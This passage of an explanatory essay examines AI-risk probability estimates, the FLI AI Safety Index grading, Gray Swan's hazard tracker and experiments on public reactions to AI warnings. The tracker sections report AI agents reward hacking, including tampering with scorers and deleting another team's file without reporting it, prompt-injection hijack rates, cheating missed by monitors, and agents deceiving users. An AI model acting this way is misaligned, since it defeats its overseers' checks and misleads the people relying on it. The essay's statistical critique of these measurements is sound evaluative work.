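Leaving out the number doesn't prevent distortion. Coxon gave no probability, as Gold recommends, but within two days a headline had attributed one to Coxon. A warning without a number is also less useful, because people with very different estimates can agree with it. Gold writes that AI "of course" poses serious risks, and someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% could say the same as someone who puts it at 30%, although they would probably support very different laws. Experiments can test how readers interpret such wording.

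Numbers make this kind of disagreement visible. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. The organisers could then look for the cause of the gap. The worried group gave weight to long theoretical arguments and to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and expected large changes to take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't apply to this use of probabilities, because finding the source of a disagreement doesn't require any of the numbers to be accurate.

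Lack of knowledge may explain some of the disagreement elsewhere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. But the AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, so learning more would not necessarily bring people's estimates closer together.

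Readers can also compare estimates over time. AI Impacts repeated its questions in 2022 and 2023 and found the same medians for extinction, even though researchers' forecast date for human-level AI had moved 13 years earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about AI's effect on society that the panel answered in 2025 and again in 2026. A change in such answers shows that opinions have changed, but not that they have become more accurate.

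Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a group's shorter-term predictions with events and found that their median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of these forecasters also gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their success with test scores shows that they weren't generally hysterical about AI, but it is weak evidence that they can predict extinction.

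Publication also lets others find mistakes. For the launch of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, but reported the answers as if they were probabilities. If everyone is certain that 70% of the panel will call progress "moderate", the probability of a majority for "moderate" is close to 100%, not 70%. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised the post and the full report after readers complained.

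Grace defends such guesses much as Lifland defended yearly forecasts, arguing that rushing a technology is a bet on low risk, just as restricting it is a bet on high risk. A reader made a similar point under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, saying that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident that restricting AI development would "likely increase" it, as they claim. They answer in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers first. This is a defensible political principle about the burden of proof, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

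The surveys disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, since thousands of researchers gave a median estimate of 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this figure is far too weak a basis for a cost-benefit calculation, because another sample or wording could easily have produced 2% or 10%.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to show how little evidence there is. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, and up to four could if all the unseen sides have one. Lohn calls 1/6 the *belief* in a star and 4/6 its *plausibility*. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides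 you have seen has a star.

For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 into the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C and plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

Suppose the evidence supports extinction at 0.1 and its absence at 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is uncommitted. Belief is 0.1 and plausibility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the expert would report a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Lohn converts such judgments to a single probability with C/(C + N), which gives 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Experts with very different amounts of evidence can arrive at the same 0.17:

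| Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Range | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.17 to 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 0.17 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and would have little reason to pay for more research. The third knows almost nothing, and a good study might change that expert's mind completely. A range would also let readers see how much had been learned from new research. If research moved half of the second expert's uncommitted 0.4 to the evidence against, the range would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.3, while the single probability would only fall from 0.17 to about 0.13.

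The method can also show where experts disagree. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could hold the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptic had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the other expert had almost no evidence either way. They should then debate the case against catastrophe. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

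But the range is easy to misunderstand. It looks like a confidence interval but has no confidence level, such as 95%, and Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on the probability. There is also more than one way to convert the range to a single probability. Lohn's formula gives 0.17, but if the expert split the uncommitted 0.4 evenly, the result would be 0.3. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 20% would act only on the second estimate.

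Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose that one expert gives 15% and another 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, and the experts' evidence is independent, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, higher than either estimate. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, Lohn's two main rules give a combined belief of 0.03 or 0.042. An analyst who has only the two published percentages can't tell which answer to use. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

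The method also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the 0.1 and 0.5 are as subjective as any p(doom). It lets the expert admit this through the uncommitted 0.4, but reporters may leave that part out. An expert who knew almost nothing could truthfully report a plausibility of 0.997, and a headline that AI extinction is "99.7% plausible" would be worse than anything written about Hubinger. It would be safer to release a sentence that is hard to quote only in part, such as "we can't rule extinction out, but only a tenth of our judgment rests on evidence for it, and four-tenths is ignorance".

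## Scorecards and trackers that rank AI companies and models

Scorecards and trackers grade or rank AI companies and models using things researchers can observe, such as how often an AI agent cheats on a test or whether a company protects whistleblowers. Estimates of extinction risk lack this kind of data, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how individual models behave.

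### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a letter

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks, reward programs for people who find flaws, and the quality of whistleblowing policies. The institute's staff gather public documents and news reports and send each company a survey. Seven experts then read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know.

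The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute converts their letters to points on the US college scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a score D for each domain. The overall score is

(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four.

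The last step turns the score back into a letter, and the published letters are consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's score of 2.28 became a C, worth 2.0, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
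| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Neither rule is more correct, but the institute's finding that three companies failed depends on which one it used. With the other rule, only Mistral would fail, and eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), would be false. The article also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

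### Fifth place by a hundredth of a point

Z.ai came fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth, 0.01 points apart. If five experts graded each domain, one of them could have produced a tie by giving Alibaba a C instead of a C- in a single domain, since that 0.3-point difference, averaged over five experts and six domains, is 0.01. In the published domain grades, Alibaba matches Z.ai in five domains and beats it in governance, with a D- against an F, so Z.ai's lead can only come from differences that the rounding hides.

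Other rankings depend on how the domains are weighted. Meta ranks fourth despite a D- for current harms, where Z.ai got a C-. If current harms counted for more than about 44% of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, Z.ai would overtake Meta (counting each published letter at its point value). Someone who cares mainly about harm to today's users could reasonably choose such a weight. Anthropic's first place is much more secure because it leads in every domain except risk assessment, where it and OpenAI both got a C+. OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total.

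The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Five Cs produce a score of 2.0, and so do two As, one C and two Fs. In the second case, a sixth expert could easily move the average by a third of a point. Confidentiality probably helps experts grade frankly, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names.

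### When a company says nothing

Companies control what they disclose, so the experts often can't tell whether a company lacks a safety practice or just hasn't published it. The institute lists this among the index's limitations. Suppose ten practices count equally, and a company reveals that it follows five and doesn't follow one, but says nothing about the other four. If silence counts as failure, the company scores 50%, but its true score could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A scorecard could print that range.

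A company also loses points directly if it doesn't answer the institute's own survey, because one indicator records whether it did. xAI had answered before but didn't for the July edition, in which it fell from fourth place to seventh. The published grades don't show how much of that fall came from worse practice and how much from missing answers. Mistral didn't answer either, and the institute wrote that Mistral "scored dead last on safety".

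Marking companies down for silence is arguably fair, since outsiders can't rely on a safeguard they know nothing about, but it makes the result partly a grade for openness. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a policy position, and a company could reject the call and still test its models carefully.

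### Comparing one edition with the next

The Future of Life Institute prints each company's December 2025 grade beside its new one, with an arrow if the grade changed. OpenAI has a down arrow because it fell from a C+ to a C. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI may have lost as little as 0.02 points or as much as 0.4. xAI also has a down arrow, but it fell from a D to a score of 0.65, a loss of at least 0.35 points. Printing the old scores as well would have let readers tell small drops from large ones.

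Rankings exaggerate small changes even more than letter grades do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In December, the companies ranked fourth to seventh all had a D.

The measure had also changed. The institute added two indicators to current harms, on serious incidents and on military use, and one expert joined the panel. A company could therefore lose points without having done anything differently. With little extra work, the experts could have given a second current-harms grade that left out the new indicators, which would have separated their effect from that of changes in company conduct.

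Short descriptions of the index can also misstate what it measures. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, December 2025) reported in its headline that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst possible grades on "an existential safety index". Existential safety was one of the index's six domains, and the one in which companies generally do worst.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 tests of how AI models behave. News reports focused on the test for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing it as intended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of reward hacking: tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a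 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
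| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios". That is impossible, because there were only 25 scenarios and one is 4% of them. Faisal confuses runs with scenarios, much as people who reported the 95% figure confused pilots with organizations.

### What two cheats in 250 runs would show

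Take a hypothetical model that Gray Swan runs 250 times, ten times in each scenario, and that cheats twice. Its score is 2/250 = 0.8%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −0.3% to 1.9%, and nobody can cheat a negative number of times. Wilson's formula works better for rare events:

(k + z²/2 ± z·√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

With k = 2 cheats, n = 250 runs and z = 1.96, the interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be more than three times the published one. In a test of this size, the 0.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol would be less than one run.

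Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 250 runs as independent. Suppose another model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. It cheats in ten runs out of 250, or 4%, and the formula gives an interval of 2.2% to 7.2%. But after the first run of each scenario, the other nine add no information. Gray Swan would effectively have one cheat in 25 observations, which gives an interval of 0.7% to 19.5%. Another set of 25 scenarios might have included none in which the model cheats, or three. The same problem arises with the 16 developers with a hundred tasks each, where the results are grouped by developer instead of by scenario.

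Most models are probably somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a repeated test is worth with

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 250 runs are worth about 68, and the interval around 0.8% widens to between 0.1% and 6.8%. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble one another, which would widen it further.

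According to Faisal, the real interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and "the pattern is clear" despite such wide ranges. It is clear at the two ends of the list, since sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. It is less clear in the middle, where the upper limit for Claude Opus 5.5 almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. As with METR's horizons, comparing two models on the same scenarios would be a better test of whether they differ than comparing their separate intervals. Gray Swan could also redraw its scenarios at random, as METR does with its tasks, rank the models each time, and print a range of places such as "fifth to eighth".

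### Other tests and other definitions

The order changes on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in ordinary content. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) ("AI cheating-rate results are out"), Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan reports the tests separately, so it doesn't have to weigh cheating against prompt injection. A company that lets an agent read strangers' emails may care more about prompt injection.

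The 94.3% is also unclear without its unit. 东方财富网 describes it as the chance of a hijack under 15 different attacks, while Faisal writes "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be 14.1 attempts. If it means that at least one of 15 attacks works, and the attacks are independent, each succeeds only about 17% of the time (1 − 0.057^(1/15)), so both 17% and 94% would accurately describe the same model.

Rates of cheating from different organisations are even harder to compare. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts at a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs, and another study in 3.4% of successful attempts. The models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts, which is the better figure to compare with NIST's. It is still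 about fifty times higher, so the different denominators explain only a little of the gap. Differences in the models and the test conditions may explain much of the rest.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one AI model to look for cheating by another, and defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its cheating rates should be treated as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. That label shows readers that the rates are more likely to be too low than too high, which a percentage alone would not.

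Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Latent Space, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform. Models from those two companies took the first seven places for reward hacking. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest, and Google's success on prompt injection is evidence against simple favouritism. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, so outsiders can't check whether the scenarios suit some companies' models. Faisal mentions the policy and the private work Gray Swan sells to developers, but quotes Kolter without mentioning his board seat.

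### Why a count of incidents can rise

Some trackers count user reports instead of running tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier sorted the reports by type and severity, rating 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, so the title is more alarming than the data.

The number of such reports is a product of three things:

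reports = tasks given to AI × share that go wrong × share of those that someone reports

Suppose that in one year people give AI agents a million tasks, 1% go wrong, and users report 1% of the failures, which makes 100 reports. The next year people give agents four million tasks, 0.5% go wrong, and users report 2% of the failures, which makes 400 reports. A chart of reports would show a fourfold rise, although each task had become half as likely to go wrong.

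The site avoids part of this problem. Its description reads "Reports, not verified events", and its monthly chart shows the share of reports at each severity level, leaving out early months with few reports. These shares don't rise just because more people post. They could still mislead if users tire of reporting small mistakes, because the share of severe reports would then grow.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a selection rather than a full count. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests and says it left out some of the cheating it found there. The list is good evidence of what agents sometimes do, such as overstepping their instructions and deceiving the user about it. But its length mostly reflects METR's choices, so a longer list next year wouldn't show that agents had become worse.

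### Showing what has changed

Gray Swan gives each chart a measurement date, invites readers to report errors, and keeps a dated log of changes, much as METR does for its time horizons. An entry on 2 December, for example, records new prompt-injection results for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September shows what can happen without such a log. 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026) ("OpenAI caught cheating on GPT-6 scores") reports that the launch post listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. and 2.0% at 5:20 p.m., and that OpenAI restored the first figure after people produced screenshots. A maths score for a rival Claude model also dropped by nearly ten points for a time. The evidence doesn't establish cheating, because someone may have pasted in numbers from the wrong version of a test. A one-line note giving the time and reason for the change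 would have answered the accusation, but 新智元 reports that OpenAI did not respond.

### Whether grades make companies disclose more

The Future of Life Institute defends simple grades on the grounds that they create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". But when the first edition gave Anthropic a C and five other companies a D+ or lower, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody". The quote comes from an IEEE Spectrum article that the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reproduces. The grades do attract attention. For the December 2025 edition alone, the institute lists coverage in the New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and many other outlets. A table of 37 indicators without grades would be unlikely to have received such coverage.

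There is some evidence that companies respond. Announcing the December edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had answered the survey. The institute publishes the full answers, which cover matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblower protections and ties to outside testers. In July, however, five companies again answered, this time out of nine instead of eight. At least one company had started answering, and xAI had stopped.

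The grades' effect on what companies do is harder to show. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose to a D+, but the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the US, so Meta may have been responding to the law rather than to its grade. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Bad grades did not prevent this, but nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

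Whether companies follow the institute's advice would be a better test of its influence than their letter grades. The institute tells OpenAI, for example, to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and tells Z.ai to publish a whistleblowing policy. A later edition could report how many of these recommendations each company had followed, and that count wouldn't depend on weights, rounding or who sat on the panel.

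## Experiments that gave people forecasts and warnings about AI

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly in the hope that bad ones will cause enough concern to put pressure on AI companies. Researchers who hesitate to release an alarming forecast usually worry that it will cause too much concern. Experiments can test how much concern a forecast causes by giving it to some people at random and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

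### Three dates for mass job losses

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on AI forecasts with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robots to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date for this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and judged policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

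According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally produced no more worry than later ones and no more support for any of the policies. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy views. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), calls the rise in concern modest and adds that only the 2060 forecast, considered alone, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026.

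The press release's headline goes beyond the experiment, which measured only how much a forecast changed people's worry. If the control group was already worried, a forecast could add little to that worry and the headline would still be false. The release's statement that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious is also hard to reconcile with its later statement about 2060.

Low credibility is a plausible explanation. In the same year, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed a random sample of Swedes. Only 28.4% expected AI ever to do all jobs as well as humans, and those who did mostly thought it was more than 20 years away. Americans with similar views would hardly have believed in 2026. But Menon and Zhang did not test whether people believed the forecasts, and the difference between the dates could be chance. If the four groups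 were equal, each had 610 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

An effect then has to exceed about 0.11 standard deviations for its 95% interval to exclude zero. If the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 and the 2026 forecast by 0.09, only the first effect would be statistically significant, even though the 0.04 difference between them would be smaller than its own standard error.

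By the same arithmetic, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and would usually have missed one of 0.05. It is therefore good evidence that a single forecast didn't greatly alarm people in 2024, but weak evidence that the forecast had no effect.

### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings worry that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines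 in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The earlier capability results come from the first experiment, and the earlier likelihood and impact results come from the second.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
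|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point and the rest not changing, so the headlines had only a small effect as warnings.

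The −0.42 is the only figure that suggests a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests at the 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed significance. The third experiment is more informative because its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

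*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children did best. The paper argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Those explanations come from older psychological research, and the message test doesn't show which of them, if any, is right. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, but this gave them no obvious reason to find that the most dramatic message did worst.

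### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* appears to show a much larger effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

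Most of that jump comes from the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and the study used the midpoint of each, so a median of 50% stands for the 40–60% range, and the next possible value is 70%. As with the medians in the AI Impacts survey, a few changed answers could account for the whole jump. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

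Even the smaller rise may not be due to the arguments. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour of something else. Some may have raised their answers because they sensed that the speaker wanted them to, a possibility mentioned in the study. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to skip the second, the results would overstate the talk's effect. According to the study, the data favour an upward shift over no overall shift by 3,734 to 1, but this ratio addresses only whether the shift was due to chance. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator, also wrote the study, so they were measuring the effect of their own event.

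A self-selected audience is also a poor guide to how people react to a number they come across in a headline. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. These results fit the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade, but people rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, when an hour of new arguments may have made them feel they had known less. The organisers could have avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning half of the people who signed up to a different talk and asking both halves the same questions.

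### Polls before and after September 2026

The controlled experiments date from 2024, when fewer people had heard such warnings. More people heard them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon published his resignation post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same, and attributes the different reaction to the post's reach and the political moment. If that is right, an experiment on wording would not have predicted the reaction.

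Polls can't separate the post's effect from everything else that happened, but they can show whether opinion changed sharply. It did not on the question of whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected more harm than good in March. The figure was 53% in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, and sampling error alone could explain the difference.

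That question concerns daily life, and fear of extinction may have behaved differently. The September poll found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. This isn't directly comparable with the 46% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned AI would end the human race, because a threat to survival is less severe than the end of the human race and the two pollsters recruit people differently. YouGov's repeated question is a better guide. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Concern had already increased after March 2025, so the September warnings can't explain all of the rise.

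Reporters sometimes overstated this concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people in a poll saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll with a similar result under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified.

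People's policy preferences also look little like panic. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) found that 64% held that view. These are ordinary political views about a technology, and none requires people to act against their own interests.

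Fear of extinction had not pushed other concerns aside either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction without naming AI, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73), and rounding could account for that difference. The belief therefore made almost no difference to people's stated priorities, though "don't care" is too strong, because someone with only two choices may care a great deal about a third issue.

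This held after September too. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that voters ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI just before the November elections. In a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. Data centers may provoke more definite views than extinction does because neighbors can object to a planned building at a council meeting.

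### What disaster researchers have found about panic

Sociologists have looked for panic in real emergencies since the 1950s and seldom found it. Enrico Quarantelli argued in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) that people flee in panic when they believe they are about to be trapped, feel powerless and think they are on their own. In most disasters these conditions don't occur together. Lee Clarke wrote in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) that one of the strongest findings from five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and tornadoes is that people rarely lose control. More often, they doubt the first warning and lose time checking it with neighbours or the news.

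Officials who withhold a warning because they expect panic may do more harm than the warning would. After the earthquake of March 2011 damaged Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a government computer system called SPEEDI forecast where radioactive material would drift. Its engineers didn't know how much the plant was releasing and had to assume an amount, so the forecasts were rough estimates. The government did not release them promptly, and people from the nearby town of Namie fled north-west and spent days in a district that the forecasts had placed in the path of the fallout (Onishi and Fackler, *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*, New York Times, 2011). Officials defended the delay by pointing to the missing data, and Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, also admitted that they had feared causing panic. But Namie's residents only needed to know the direction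 of the fallout, which the system could forecast from the wind.

People do sometimes react more strongly than officials intend. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Most drove away calmly and returned within days. Many of the trips turned out to be unnecessary, but leaving was reasonable because the plant's owner and the authorities had given conflicting accounts of the danger.

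### Where an AI forecast differs from a flood warning

Both the 2024 experiments and disaster research found that most people don't become frantic when an expert tells them something frightening. The comparison also supports publishing an incomplete estimate when the known part would help someone decide, as knowing the wind direction would have helped people in Namie.

People who receive a flood warning can move uphill within the hour, but the forecast that AI may surpass human experts in 2027 gives ordinary readers nothing comparable to do. They could also worry about AI for years, much longer than a flood lasts. If forecasts cause harm, it may therefore be through slow decisions, such as leaving university or no longer saving for retirement, which disaster researchers would not see at the scene.

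It is also harder to say when such a decision counts as panic. A person who jumps from a window although the stairs are clear has plainly acted against their interests. Lifland's prospective law student is a less obvious case, because giving up law school over a 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation might be a serious mistake, but at 70% it might be sensible. Whether the student has panicked depends partly on whether the forecast was sound, which nobody knows when it comes out.

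Trust in AI warnings also differs from trust in flood forecasts, because some of the most prominent AI warnings come from staff of companies that develop and sell the technology, while flood forecasters don't create the hazard they warn about. In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A reader may suspect that a company's warning is advertising, or conclude that the company should simply stop developing AI.

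Mistaken forecasts may do more damage than frightening ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms. A weather service can slowly regain trust because it issues thousands of warnings, but an AI forecaster may get few further chances after a prominent date passes without incident, even if the forecast gave that date only a 25% probability.

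### Effects the experiments could miss

Menon and Zhang's participants read one forecast once. Outside an experiment, people see similar claims repeatedly. Suppose each exposure raises worry by 0.05 standard deviations, too little for their experiment to detect reliably, and a share *f* of the accumulated effect fades before the next exposure. The total eventually approaches

0.05 / f.

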